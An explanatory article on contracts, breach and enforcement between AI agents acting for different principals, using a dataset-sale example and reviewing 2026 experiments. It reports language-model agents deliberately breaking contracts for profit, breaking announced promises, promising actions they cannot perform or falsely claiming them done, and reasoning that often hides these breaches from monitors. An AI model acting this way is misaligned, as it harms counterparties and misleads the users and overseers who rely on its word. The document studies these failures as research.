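# Contracts, specifications and enforceable remedies between AI agents with different principals

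## AI agents, their principals and the problem a contract solves

An AI agent is a software system that uses tools to act, for example to negotiate, place orders, make payments or send files. Most agents today run on large language models. The agents that matter for trade are those that can commit somebody's money. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that the international standard on AI terminology defines the term more broadly, as any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts towards goals, which would arguably include a thermostat.

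An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two agents that trade usually have different principals. To each side, the other is the counterparty, a term that can mean either the agent or its principal. The principals' interests conflict in ordinary ways, because the buyer wants a low price, the seller wants a high one, and each would prefer the other to perform first.

A contract is an agreement that states what each side owes. Breach is failure to do what the contract requires (experimental papers often call it defection), and a remedy is what the injured side receives, or the side in breach loses, as a result. People have long used contracts to deal with strangers whose intentions they could not know. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) attributes this to the institutions that back written contracts, since anyone who breaks a contract may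 be penalized and so has a reason to keep it. It is an open question how much of this still works when software negotiates and performs the contract on both sides.

### Loyalty to a principal and reliability towards a counterparty

Much of the writing on AI agents concerns the relation between an agent and its own principal. Economists study this relation as the principal-agent problem, in which the principal cannot fully observe or control what the agent does. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe "double agents", which appear to serve the user while favouring a developer, a platform or an advertiser. Human agents owe their principals a legal duty of loyalty, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) draws on that duty for software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the awkward case of a single company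 that develops and operates the agents on both sides of a sale.

Even if every agent did exactly what served its principal, the counterparty would be no safer. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that holds someone's banking credentials. The agent should not donate the money to charity, however good the cause, or accept a bad deal because the other side asked politely. But if it applies the same priority after signing, it will break the deal whenever a breach leaves its principal better off. A loyal agent will keep the deal if its principal cares about honesty or fears a lawsuit, but the counterparty is then relying on the principal's interests, which the agent only carries out.

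Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, make the distinction precise with three model agents. A "rational complier" maximises its own payoff within the contract. A "rational exploiter" faces a complier and maximises its own payoff without that limit. A "rational conditional complier" keeps the contract until it observes a violation, then switches to defending itself. All three pursue their own side's payoff, so the complier and the exploiter are equally loyal to their principals, and the exploiter earns its principal more when breach is profitable. The language-model agents they tested breached contracts with cooperative counterparties in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes.

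Agency law settles when an agent's signature binds the principal, but it does not close this gap, because a bound principal can still fail to perform. It is still necessary because, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* explains, third parties could never rely on an agent if principals could keep the profitable deals and disavow the rest.

### The dataset deal

Suppose a buyer's agent hires a seller's agent to deliver a cleaned dataset. The dataset is worth 1,400 dollars to the buyer, costs the seller 700 to produce, and is priced at 1,000. If the seller delivers and the buyer pays, the buyer gains 400 dollars and the seller gains 300.

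| What happens | Buyer | Seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Both perform | +400 | +300 |
| Buyer pays first, seller delivers nothing | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| Seller delivers first, buyer does not pay | +1,400 | −700 |

If the buyer pays first, the seller ends with 300 dollars by delivering and 1,000 by delivering nothing, so it gains 700 by defaulting. If the seller delivers first, the buyer ends with 400 dollars by paying and 1,400 by not paying, so it gains 1,000 by defaulting. Each agent can work this out in advance, and an agent loyal to its principal will refuse to go first. Both principals then get nothing from a deal that would have gained them 700 dollars in total.

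Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, argues that exchange is always sequential because some time passes between what one side gives and what it gets back, and in that interval at least one party can renege. In his model, the first player decides whether to start. If it does, the second can perform and receive W, or renege and receive a larger amount, α, which leaves the first with a loss, δ. With the buyer going first, W is 300, α is 1,000 and δ is −1,000; with the seller going first, they are 400, 1,400 and −700. The only outcome in which each player would actually follow its plan when its turn came is that the first player does not start.

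In the last row of the table, the payoffs still add up to 700, because the dataset exists and the buyer is using it. The breach itself destroys no value, but value is lost when a seller's agent foresees the breach and never begins the work.

### Why a bare promise changes nothing

Now suppose the buyer pays first and the seller's agent promises in writing to deliver by Friday. On Friday the agent can still spend 700 to deliver and end with 300, or spend nothing and keep 1,000, because the promise changes neither payoff. The buyer also learns little from the promise, since a seller would make it whether or not it intended to deliver. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, and Wyse and colleagues apply the term to AI agents' assurances.

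Greif requires a party to be able to perform as well as willing. The seller's side usually knows better than the buyer's whether its tools can clean this particular data. If the seller's side can win the job by overstating what its tools can do, the buyer has no reason to believe its claims.

Developers might train agents to keep their word, so that a promise would affect their decisions after all. Sending such an agent might even benefit the principal: Sajja and colleagues cite the argument that committing to compliance is rational because others will then agree to deal with you. But the counterparty has to know it is facing an agent of this kind, and a client often cannot inspect the other side's agent. Ciliberto and colleagues also write that training can make compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

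How likely would be enough? At a price of 1,000, a buyer that pays first breaks even on average if the chance of delivery is 1,000/1,400, or about 71 per cent. A seller that delivers first needs a 70 per cent chance of payment. The price can move to compensate for risk, as interest does on a doubtful loan, but only so far. An honest seller will not go below 700, and at that price the buyer still needs even odds. Likewise the buyer will not go above 1,400, where the seller needs even odds too. Below 50 per cent no price rescues the deal in either order. (This assumes that both sides care only about averages and that a party either performs fully or not at all.)

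### Hold-up

A party can exploit a counterparty that has moved first by not paying or, more subtly, by reopening the terms. In a hold-up, one party makes an investment that loses value outside the relationship, and the other uses that fact to extract better terms. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) uses the case of Fisher Body, which built plants to supply car bodies to General Motors. The plants were worth more inside that relationship than outside it, so once they were built, General Motors could threaten to stop buying and thereby capture part of the return that Fisher had expected.

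The seller of the dataset is exposed in the same way. Suppose it has spent its 700 on cleaning the data to the buyer's own format, and nobody else would pay more than 200 for it. The buyer's agent now offers 500 instead of 1,000. If the seller's agent accepts, its principal loses 200. If it refuses and sells elsewhere, its principal loses 500. The 700 is already spent, so a loyal agent takes the 500, and the buyer's gain rises from 400 to 900. This is harder to recognise as a breach than an unpaid invoice, because the dataset has changed hands and the seller has agreed to the new price.

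A seller that expects this can ask for payment up front, but then the buyer is exposed instead. A buyer that has paid 1,000 and has no other source is still better off paying up to another 1,400 than going without the data. One party is always exposed in this way when costs come early and benefits come late. Wyse and colleagues give the everyday example of a customer who pays a contractor for a house that will not be ready for over a year.

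### What people rely on besides the text

People face payoffs like these constantly and trade anyway. Greif's explanation is that institutions link past conduct to future reward, so people lose something by reneging. In the dataset deal, the seller delivers if default would cost it more than 700 elsewhere, and the buyer pays if default would cost it more than 1,000. A court judgment, a damaged reputation or the loss of a repeat customer can impose such a cost, and shared custom helps by settling what each side may expect. Greif adds that any account of such an arrangement must explain why offenders do not simply flee.

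An AI agent can disappear more easily than a human trader. It can copy itself, split into a swarm or cease to exist when its task ends. Arbel and colleagues reckon that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or creating a corporate one. This affects each of the four supports.

A claim for breach of contract needs a defendant, and the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person that can answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be liable. The claimant therefore has to trace the agent's act to a human or a firm, which may be abroad or unable to pay. Firms must register with a state before they can sue and be sued in its courts, as Hadfield and Koh observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), but no comparable system of identity and registration yet exists for AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a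 registry that would link each agent to an identified legal person, in a form that a machine could check when the agent acts.

Reputation restrains an agent less when it can easily drop a bad name and start again under a new one. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) is mainly concerned with this problem. Hadfield and Koh add that agents might erase or falsify their histories if record-keeping is not sound.

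Repeated dealing depends on the same counterparty returning and behaving as it did before. An agent may keep its name while its developer updates its model and its operator rewrites its instructions. Ten good deliveries from such an agent are weaker evidence about the eleventh than ten from a human supplier.

Custom is the hardest of the four to assess. Human businesses rely heavily on informal understandings, and shared norms fill the gaps when a contract is incomplete, meaning that it does not cover every situation that can arise. Hadfield and Koh treat building agents that can use norms in this way as an unsolved design problem.

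These weaknesses matter most when an agent has no lasting principal that anyone can identify. If a large, well-known company runs the seller's agent, it makes little difference how many copies of the agent the company starts or deletes, because the company has an address, assets and a reputation to protect. Even a good record gives only limited assurance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents with assured day-to-day performance may come under extreme pressure to defect when the stakes are high.

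### The parts of a contract

The bare promise lacked a consequence tied to an event that both sides can observe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes binding an agent in advance as the natural remedy for distrust, but others can exploit an agent that has bound itself too rigidly. A buyer that irrevocably commits to pay 1,000 on Friday, whatever arrives, takes the same risk as a buyer that pays first. Payment has to depend on delivery, so the parties need to agree on what counts as delivery and who checks it.

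Ciliberto and colleagues give an example in which a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Throughout the job, spending must stay within 2,000 euros, the passport may go only to the consulate, and every hotel must rate at least 7 out of 10. An AI model that both sides choose at signing rates the hotels, using a fixed prompt. A third party or program holds the agency's 300-euro fee in escrow until agreed conditions are met. The fee goes to the agency once all three nights are booked and the visa is granted, and back to the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days run out.

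Each of those terms settles a point over which the two sides could later quarrel. The dataset deal needs its own answers.

| Part of the contract | Question it must answer | In the dataset deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | What must the seller deliver, and within which limits? | Which errors must be gone, and how many may remain? |
| Gap-filling | What do the parties owe in a situation that no clause covers? | What if the source files turn out to contain personal data? |
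| Timing | Who performs when, and in what order? | Does any of the 1,000 dollars move before the data does? |
| Remedy | What does a breach cost, and who receives it? | Can the seller still come out ahead by keeping the money? |
| Proof | Who decides whether the delivery meets the specification, and on what evidence? | Who runs the tests, and on which copy of the file? |
| Enforcement by software | Which steps can a program carry out or block by itself? | Can a program release the payment when the tests pass? |
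| Legal backing | Which person or company answers for a breach, and where? | Whom does the buyer sue if the seller's agent no longer exists? |

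## How AI agents behave when nothing enforces the agreement

In the dataset deal, a seller's agent that already holds the buyer's 1,000 dollars gains 700 for its principal by delivering nothing. A language model might still keep the agreement, because developers train their models to be honest as well as useful. Experiments published in 2026 tested whether models do so when no court, deposit or reputation backs the agreement.

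### A catering contract that runs for 11 weeks

Sajja and colleagues built ContractSim, a simulation of a supply contract from the first offer to the last payment. In its main scenario, a customer hires a caterer for 11 weeks. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks and the caterer delivers in the five even-numbered weeks, so the customer moves first and last. The customer has 200 dollars and needs at least one pizza, one pasta and one soup in every delivery week. The caterer starts with 20 or 40 dollars and has to buy mozzarella, basil and tomatoes before it can cook.

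The scenario comes in six versions, which differ in how much luck matters, how much the dishes are worth to the customer and how much money the caterer starts with. In the two versions where luck matters least, ingredients have fixed prices and always arrive. In the two where it matters most, prices change at random, the caterer may receive as little as half of an order it paid for in full, and leftovers can spoil. Only the caterer sees any of this. After signing, the two sides cannot talk, renegotiate or get a refund. The customer's only action is to pay, and it may pay nothing.

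The researchers tested Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), and gave each model one goal. The customer had to maximise its remaining money plus the value of the dishes it received, and the caterer had to maximise its profit.

### Easy agreement, uneven contracts

In each version, each model negotiated three times with every model, including itself, for a total of 162 negotiations. The agents wrote in ordinary language and had up to 50 rounds. Every contract had to state the price of each dish, the quantity for each delivery week and the amount of each payment. These contracts specify more than many real ones do, so vague wording explains little of the results that follow.

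The agents signed a contract in 159 of the 162 negotiations. To judge the contracts, the researchers calculated what each side could expect if both performed and each stopped once the other broke the deal. By this measure, 84.9 per cent of the contracts benefited both sides, and the other 15.1 per cent left a principal worse off than walking away. Most of the harmful contracts came from the versions with the most luck. In the four versions with less luck, all nine pairings of models reached contracts that were good for both sides on average. In the two versions with the most luck, only three of the nine pairings did so with low-value dishes, and seven did with high-value dishes.

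A fairly crude bargaining program did better than the models. It opened with an ambitious demand, revealed nothing about its own position and lowered the demand as the deadline approached. Its lead widened as luck mattered more. The models also often turned down a good offer and later accepted a worse one.

Some of the contracts were hard to keep from the day they were signed. The researchers estimated the chance that a careful caterer could perform each contract in full. The average was 90.0 per cent, but only 77.4 per cent of the contracts reached the researchers' standard of 95 per cent. None of the signed contracts contained a contingency clause, which changes the parties' obligations if a named event occurs. Such a clause can help, for instance by letting the caterer replace a missing pizza with two portions of pasta or make up the shortfall a week later. When the researchers added a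 line telling the agents to beware of default and consider contingency clauses, the agents included them, but the contracts became hardly more complete or more likely to succeed.

### How often the agents broke contracts

A badly negotiated contract might invite a breach, so the researchers tested performance separately from negotiation. They wrote 180 contracts themselves, covering the six versions, five levels of difficulty and six arrangements of contingency clauses. They gave each contract to an agent that had taken no part in any negotiation. The counterparties were programs that followed the three strategies from the previous section: one always complied, one exploited the other side by never paying or never delivering, and one complied until it saw a breach. The researchers count 4,860 games, which fits 3,240 games with a language model on one side and 1,620 between programs.

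The games against the conditional complier are the most informative. It keeps the agreement for as long as the model does, so if the model breaches first, the breach is unprovoked.

| Model | Unprovoked breach as customer | Unprovoked breach as supplier | Deliberate, as customer | Deliberate, as supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
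| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% | 94.9% | 50.0% |

The first two columns show what share of 180 games had an unprovoked breach. The last two show what share of those breaches the researchers' classifier, described below, marked as deliberate.

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke nine contracts in ten, yet it paid correctly in 83 per cent of the payment weeks before any breach by the caterer. The researchers found that it typically withheld the final payment, once all the goods had arrived and the caterer had nothing left to withhold in return. A customer that makes five payments and skips the sixth has paid correctly 83 per cent of the time.

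GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of 366.1 dollars in money and food, against 343.8 for a complying program in the same role. Both figures include the 200 dollars that the customer started with, so the model gained about 166 dollars from the trade and the program about 144, a difference of roughly 15 per cent. When the researchers excluded any gains the model made in weeks when it was in breach, its average fell to 335.9, below the complying program, so its whole advantage came from breaking the contract rather than managing it better.

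Suppliers may have more to gain from a breach than customers do. A customer that never paid anything gained nothing from the conditional complier, which stopped delivering. But a caterer that took the first payment and cooked nothing made 56.3 dollars, while a complying caterer made 49.0 over the whole contract. That difference is a little under two standard errors, so the two strategies may be equally profitable. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made 53.9 and 54.7 dollars, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which breached least, made 40.7.

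In the versions where luck plays a part, the researchers found no fall in breaches when contracts were easier to keep. The models breached about as often when a careful supplier had a 95 per cent chance of performing as when it had a 55 per cent chance, and extra contingency clauses did not help either. However, the main experiments used one fixed sequence of random events, on which the complying supplier failed in only 2.8 per cent of games, so even most of the contracts that looked difficult could be performed. This makes it clearer that circumstances did not force the models to breach, but it provides less evidence about contracts that become impossible to perform halfway through.

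The models were better at protecting themselves. When the counterparty never performed, they stopped performing too in 89.5 to 100 per cent of the games where they had the chance. Some were slow to stop. As a supplier to a customer that never paid, Claude Opus 5 lost 19.6 dollars on average before it stopped supplying and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 11.4, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

### Deliberate breach and failed attempts

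A caterer that fails to deliver a pizza may have chosen to keep the money or may have run out of an ingredient. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified each agent's first unprovoked breach by reading the reasoning behind it and the record of orders, deliveries and payments. It labelled a breach deliberate if the agent knowingly did less than it owed for profit, and a planning failure if the agent meant to comply but lacked ingredients or cash, or took an action that did not match its own plan. The third label covered agents that misread the contract and believed they were complying.

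On average across the models, 93.6 per cent of customer breaches were deliberate. None were planning failures, which is expected because a customer with money left only has to hand it over. For suppliers, an average of 55.6 per cent of breaches were deliberate, but the models differed widely. Gemini 3.6 Flash's breaches usually came from bad planning. It deliberately shortchanged the customer in 8 of its 180 games, or about 4 per cent, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 67, or 37 per cent. In one of these, Claude Opus 5 delivered everything it had promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then stopped, reasoning that it would lose less money by giving up those payments than by earning them.

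These labels deserve some caution because the researchers describe the analysis as preliminary, one model assigned the labels in a single pass, and a model's written reasoning may not show what drove its decision. For GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, 63 of the 162 breaches were excluded because they had no usable reasoning. Still, a customer that can afford a payment is unlikely to withhold it by accident, so the high figure for customers is believable even without the reasoning.

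### What an added instruction changed

The researchers then reran the performance games with an extra instruction in the agent's prompt. In one version, they told the agent not to violate the contract unilaterally, and to plan ahead so that it would not have to. In another, they told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same counterparty if it breached. These instructions reduced breach rates to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The lowest rate equals the failure rate of the program that always tried to comply. Telling the agent only to plan ahead under uncertainty made no significant difference.

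Honesty cost the agents money under both kinds of instruction. The customers' results fell towards those of the complying program, as expected, since they no longer kept the last payment. The suppliers' results fell well below the program's. Suppliers trying never to fall short may have bought too many ingredients, though the researchers do not establish the cause. Gemini 3.6 Flash seemed to avoid the loss as a customer, but only because it continued to breach the agreement.

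Encouragingly, the models evidently can keep a contract when instructed to. But the agent's principal writes the instruction and also profits from the breach. In the dataset deal, the buyer cannot read the prompt of the seller's agent, so cannot know whether it contains the honest version. Sajja and colleagues similarly warn that principals may themselves encourage breach for profit, and they conclude that agents will need real institutional incentives. The announcement of repeated dealing only described such an incentive, though the description was enough to change the agents' behavior. An agent might stop believing the announcement if it learned from experience that nobody came back for a second contract.

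### Promises in one-shot games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler problem than ContractSim's long contract, with one public promise followed by one private choice. The paper tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six textbook games with three to five players.

In one of these games, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally. Suppose one of three players has promised all five tokens and contributes none. It keeps five tokens but its share of the pool falls by 2.5, so it gains 2.5 overall, while each of the others loses 2.5. The researchers told a model what every player, including the model itself, had announced, and asked what it would really do. They repeated this for every distinct combination of announcements.

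On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The number of players made little difference.

Not every broken promise counted here is cheating. In another game, at least one player has to volunteer or everybody suffers. If two players have promised to volunteer, either can back out and gain a dollar at nobody's expense. Shi and colleagues call such departures win-win, and the models made them in 72.9 per cent of the cases where one was available. Where a profitable departure would hurt the group, they made it in 38.4 per cent. The lower figure is the better guide to contracts, because a breach usually harms the counterparty. The models also sometimes broke promises at their own expense. They did so to the group's benefit in 27.7 per cent of the cases that allowed it, and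 to nobody's benefit in 19.3 per cent. At least some of the departures that benefited nobody look like arithmetic mistakes.

The design may also push the overall figure higher than it would be in real dealings. The researchers assigned the promises so that every model faced the same temptations. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own as well. That is plausible, but a model that chose its own promises might promise only what it meant to do. Working through every combination also produces some strange plans that it is common sense to back out of, such as a whole group announcing a visit to a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half of them go.

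The researchers also checked whether the models showed signs of knowing they were breaking a promise. GPT-5.1 scored the explanations behind 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale. For most models, most explanations scored low, meaning that they either omitted the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. This seems to conflict with the deliberate breaches in ContractSim. Part of the reason may be that Shi and colleagues asked only for brief reasoning, whereas the models in ContractSim reasoned at length. A developer or counterparty who searched an agent's reasoning for words like "deceive" or "betray" would miss most of these cases.

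### Promises an agent has no means to keep

An agent can also fail because it promised something it cannot do. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that offers to remind its user of something tomorrow, although it runs only when the user writes to it. They call this an empty commitment and distinguish three causes. The agent may lack a tool for the task, it may not be running when the time comes, or the task may depend on a third person whom it has no way to instruct.

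The researchers sent 293 requests for services such as reminders, monitoring and callbacks to four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With no tools and no information about their own set-up, the models promised something they could not do in 37.2 per cent of replies and claimed to have done something they had not in 8.7 per cent, for a total failure rate of 45.9 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies. Its rate was low mostly because it declined requests or explained how users could do the tasks themselves. The comparison is somewhat less reliable because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own.

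The figure for the small models is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use. Human reviewers disagreed with about three in ten of the failures that the automatic checker flagged in a validation sample, and excluding all such cases lowers the rate to 31.5 per cent. The researchers also wrote about half of the requests from templates, and 51.7 per cent of replies to those were failures, compared with 26.2 per cent of replies to requests from a collection of voice-assistant commands. The study covered only promises to users, so how often agents make empty promises to a counterparty is still unknown.

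In the dataset deal, for example, the seller's agent might promise to correct any errors that the buyer reports within a week, and the buyer might pay extra for that guarantee. If the agent's operator shuts it down after delivery and nobody else takes over the task, the promise was already empty when the agent made it.

Giving the models the right tool, a scheduler, helped a good deal, but they still failed in 14.8 per cent of replies. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for more details, they did not make the tool call for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed one. In these cases the agent could have kept its promise and had no apparent reason to break it, but it never set the reminder.

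Tang and colleagues tried three repairs. The simplest, a few sentences explaining when the model runs and what it can remember, cut failures from 45.9 to 25.0 per cent for models with no tools but had no effect on models with a scheduler. The second, a stricter instruction never to promise an action without scheduling it, cut failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools but only 4.4 points with a scheduler, where refusals of requests the models could have met also rose by 8.8 points. In the third, a checker examined each reply and had the model rewrite the faulty ones. This cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 points with a scheduler, where needless refusals rose by 0.8 points. The rewriting made replies more honest, but it did not add the missing tool calls.

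A buyer that has paid 1,000 dollars in advance loses the same amount whether the seller's agent deliberately kept the money or had no means of producing the file, but the two failures have to be prevented differently. A penalty gives a calculating agent a reason to deliver, but it doesn't help an agent that lacks the right tool unless the threat leads its principal to supply the tool or stop the agent from making the promise. Inability is in one respect the easier problem, because inspecting an agent's set-up before signing can often reveal it, though a counterparty usually cannot make that inspection.

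### How much the instructions explain

The obvious objection to ContractSim is that agents that breached may have done so because of their instructions. ContractSim told them to maximise utility or profit in a game where breach was profitable, so a model that keeps the last 30 dollars may just be following its instructions.

The performance prompts never mentioned a penalty for breach or called the contract binding, and they stated that a payment could be zero. The large effect of the added instructions also suggests that the models had no fixed policy of cheating. However, the prompts did tell the agents to perform the contract, in a way that maximised utility. Those two aims conflict when the last payment falls due, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually favoured the money. A real principal could easily write something just as ambiguous, such as a request to carry out the contract and keep costs as low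 as possible. The breach rates are therefore best read as showing how the models behave under a commercial instruction that leaves honesty out, rather than as a measure of their general character.

The experiment also removed one reason to keep a promise, which is that others will deal only with an agent they expect to perform. In the performance games the contract was already in force, so the agent didn't need to persuade anyone to sign. Even before signing, this reason rules out only large breaches, as Sajja and colleagues acknowledge. A buyer that expects a slightly defective dataset, worth 1,300 dollars instead of 1,400, still gains 300 by paying 1,000, so the seller's agent can supply that dataset without losing the deal.

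ContractSim compared the models with programs, so it doesn't show how many human customers would also have kept the last payment, but related work suggests that people and models behave differently. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reviews laboratory studies by Ellingsen and Johannesson, in which people's promises and threats reduced hold-up without an enforceable contract, partly because people care about fairness. In the paper's own study, the agents' investment decisions differed from people's and were closer to what theory predicts for self-interested players. The paper also describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues (2025) on contracts between an employer and a worker. Human employers often relied on trust and a voluntary bonus, whereas language models in the employer's role chose enforceable contracts, and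 reasoning models did so even more. If this pattern holds generally, agents will be less inclined than people to show goodwill or rely on it.

Breach rates also varied with the setting of the simulation. Sajja and colleagues retold the roughest, low-value version, set in catering, as hotel cleaning, with every sum multiplied by 100, and as AI model hosting, with every sum multiplied by 1,000. The underlying game stayed the same. Averaged over both roles and all three kinds of counterparty, unprovoked breach by Claude Opus 5 rose from 32.0 per cent in catering to 43.8 in cleaning and 56.7 in hosting. For GPT-5.6 Sol it rose from 58.0 to 63.1 and 70.2, while for Gemini 3.6 Flash it stayed between 22 and 27 per cent. The researchers treat the three settings as broadly consistent, and breach was common in all of them. But two of the three models broke more contracts in the story about large sums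 and computing services, which is closer to the trades that businesses would hand to agents. Because the story and the sums changed together, the comparison cannot show which caused the increase.

### A marketplace with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* offers some evidence of how agents behave when they trade people's actual possessions rather than simulated pizzas. The company set up a week-long marketplace for employees at its San Francisco office, with AI agents on both sides of every sale. NDTV reports that 69 employees took part in December 2025, each with a budget of 100 dollars. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed them before trading began, and the agents listed items, haggled and closed deals on a private Slack platform. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports 186 transactions, from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over 4,000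 dollars, which works out to about 22 dollars per deal.

As in ContractSim, the agents in the trial had little trouble reaching agreements, but the trial is much weaker evidence about whether agents keep them. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, the employees exchanged the goods themselves afterwards. The agents had no goods to withhold, and the employees who did would have had to face their colleagues if they kept both the money and the item. A field test of whether agents keep their agreements would have to let them trade with strangers and leave them in control of delivery or final payment after signing.

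## Unstated terms and who fills the gaps

The catering contracts in ContractSim stated every price, quantity and payment, so the researchers could always point to the clause that an agent had broken. Most real contracts leave more out. Suppose the dataset passes every test that the contract lists, and the buyer then finds strangers' names and phone numbers in a column of free-text notes. No clause mentions personal data. Whether the seller is in breach depends on whether the contract contains an unstated term, an obligation that a reasonable party would read into it although no clause says so. (Lawyers usually call this an implied term.)

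### Why contracts leave things out

Economists compare real contracts with an ideal called the complete contingent contract, which sets out what each party must do and will receive in every situation that could arise. Nobody writes one, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons from several decades of economics and law.

The simplest reason contracts leave terms unstated is that people do not foresee everything. They also leave out events they could foresee when a clause isn't worth the effort of writing. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening and a clause about it would then save 2,000 dollars, the clause is worth 20 dollars, which buys very little of a lawyer's time. Even contracts that look complete usually have unstated terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a seller who promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas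 next Tuesday for 200 dollars. Neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

Sometimes both parties know a fact that neither could prove to a court. The buyer of the dataset may know that the seller's agent guessed at missing values instead of looking them up, but be unable to prove it. Economists call such a fact observable but unverifiable. A bonus for careful work is hard to enforce if no court can tell whether the work was careful. Paying only for what a court can check may make things worse. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for a measurable task can draw effort away from an unmeasurable one. Their example is a teacher who earns more when test scores rise, and so spends less time teaching creative problem-solving. A seller's agent that earns a bonus for each duplicate record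 it removes has the same reason to neglect other problems in the file.

Other gaps are deliberate. The parties may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or may prefer to leave the question to a judge who will know more than they do. One party may also keep quiet because raising the subject would reveal information the other side could use. A seller's agent that noticed phone numbers in the source files might not mention them, since the buyer would probably ask for extra work or a lower price. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) point out in *Generative Gap Filling* that parties sometimes sign knowing that they disagree, because settling the point doesn't seem worth it.

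When the contract doesn't cover a situation, somebody still has to decide what happens. In the 1980s, the economists Grossman, Hart and Moore recommended giving ownership of the important assets to whichever party's decisions outside the contract most affect the joint profit. For the dataset, those assets might be the cleaning scripts. A buyer that owned them could rerun them itself when it found a problem, and would depend less on the seller's goodwill.

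### How people fill the gaps

The law supplies many missing terms through default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. For example, the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, supplies a reasonable price or delivery time if the contract omits one. Most default rules copy what typical parties would have wanted, so the parties don't have to write it down. In 1989, Ayres and Gertner proposed another kind, the penalty default, which is chosen to be unwelcome to the better-informed party so that it has a reason to disclose what it knows. A rule that made sellers liable for any personal data they had not disclosed would work this way. People seem to take default rules into account. Arbel and Hoffman cite a field experiment in which Listokin estimated that buyers price a contract with no warranty clause much as if it contained the legal default.

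Judges also infer missing terms from the rest of the deal. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, a 1917 New York case, Wood held the exclusive right to market a designer's goods in return for a share of the profits, but the contract never required him to try. Judge Cardozo read in a promise of reasonable efforts, because otherwise Wood could have tied up her business and done nothing. English courts read in a term if both parties would have answered "Oh, of course!" to a bystander who suggested it during negotiations. American law also requires the parties to perform in good faith, which limits how far one side can use the exact wording to defeat the purpose of the deal.

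Trade custom fills gaps too, as long as both sides belong to the trade. Arbel and Hoffman mention a Swiss buyer and a New York seller who went to court over whether "chicken" meant only young birds or also included stewing fowl. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein has questioned how often consistent customs exist even among merchants who know each other well. Trade between AI agents is too new to have many customs of its own.

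The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay reported in 1963 that American manufacturers often planned their deals loosely and settled disputes without consulting the contract, because they wanted to keep doing business with each other. Ian Macneil developed this into a theory of relational contracts, in which many obligations come from the relationship itself. Economists later formalized part of the idea in models such as Levin's (2003), where the parties keep promises that no court would enforce as long as future trade is worth more to them than breaking the promise now. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the legal scholars' version is broader, since it includes guilt and shame as well as lost business, and covers both where obligations come from and why people honour them.

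The economists' version works better for small gaps than for large breaches. Suppose the seller earns 300 dollars on a typical deal, and the buyer will leave for good if the seller lets it down. If each deal has a probability *p* of leading to another, the seller's expected future profit is 300 × *p*/(1 − *p*). Taking the buyer's money and delivering nothing gains the seller 700 dollars, so the prospect of future trade deters this only if *p* is at least 70 per cent. But if removing the phone numbers would cost 150 dollars, that prospect is enough to justify doing it when *p* is at least a third. The calculation assumes that the buyer notices the phone numbers and can recognise the same seller next time.

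### The worker, the boxes and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about designers and their machines rather than about trade, but their argument shows what an agent needs to honour an incomplete contract. They begin by comparing a contract to a reward function, the formula that scores a machine's behaviour during training. Designers, like people who draft contracts, cannot foresee every situation, so the reward will always leave something out, even with better engineering.

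Their example comes from Amodei and colleagues (2016). A robot earns reward for moving boxes across a room and learns its route while the room is empty. Later a vase of water stands in the way. Only boxes affect the reward, so the robot ignores the vase and knocks it over.

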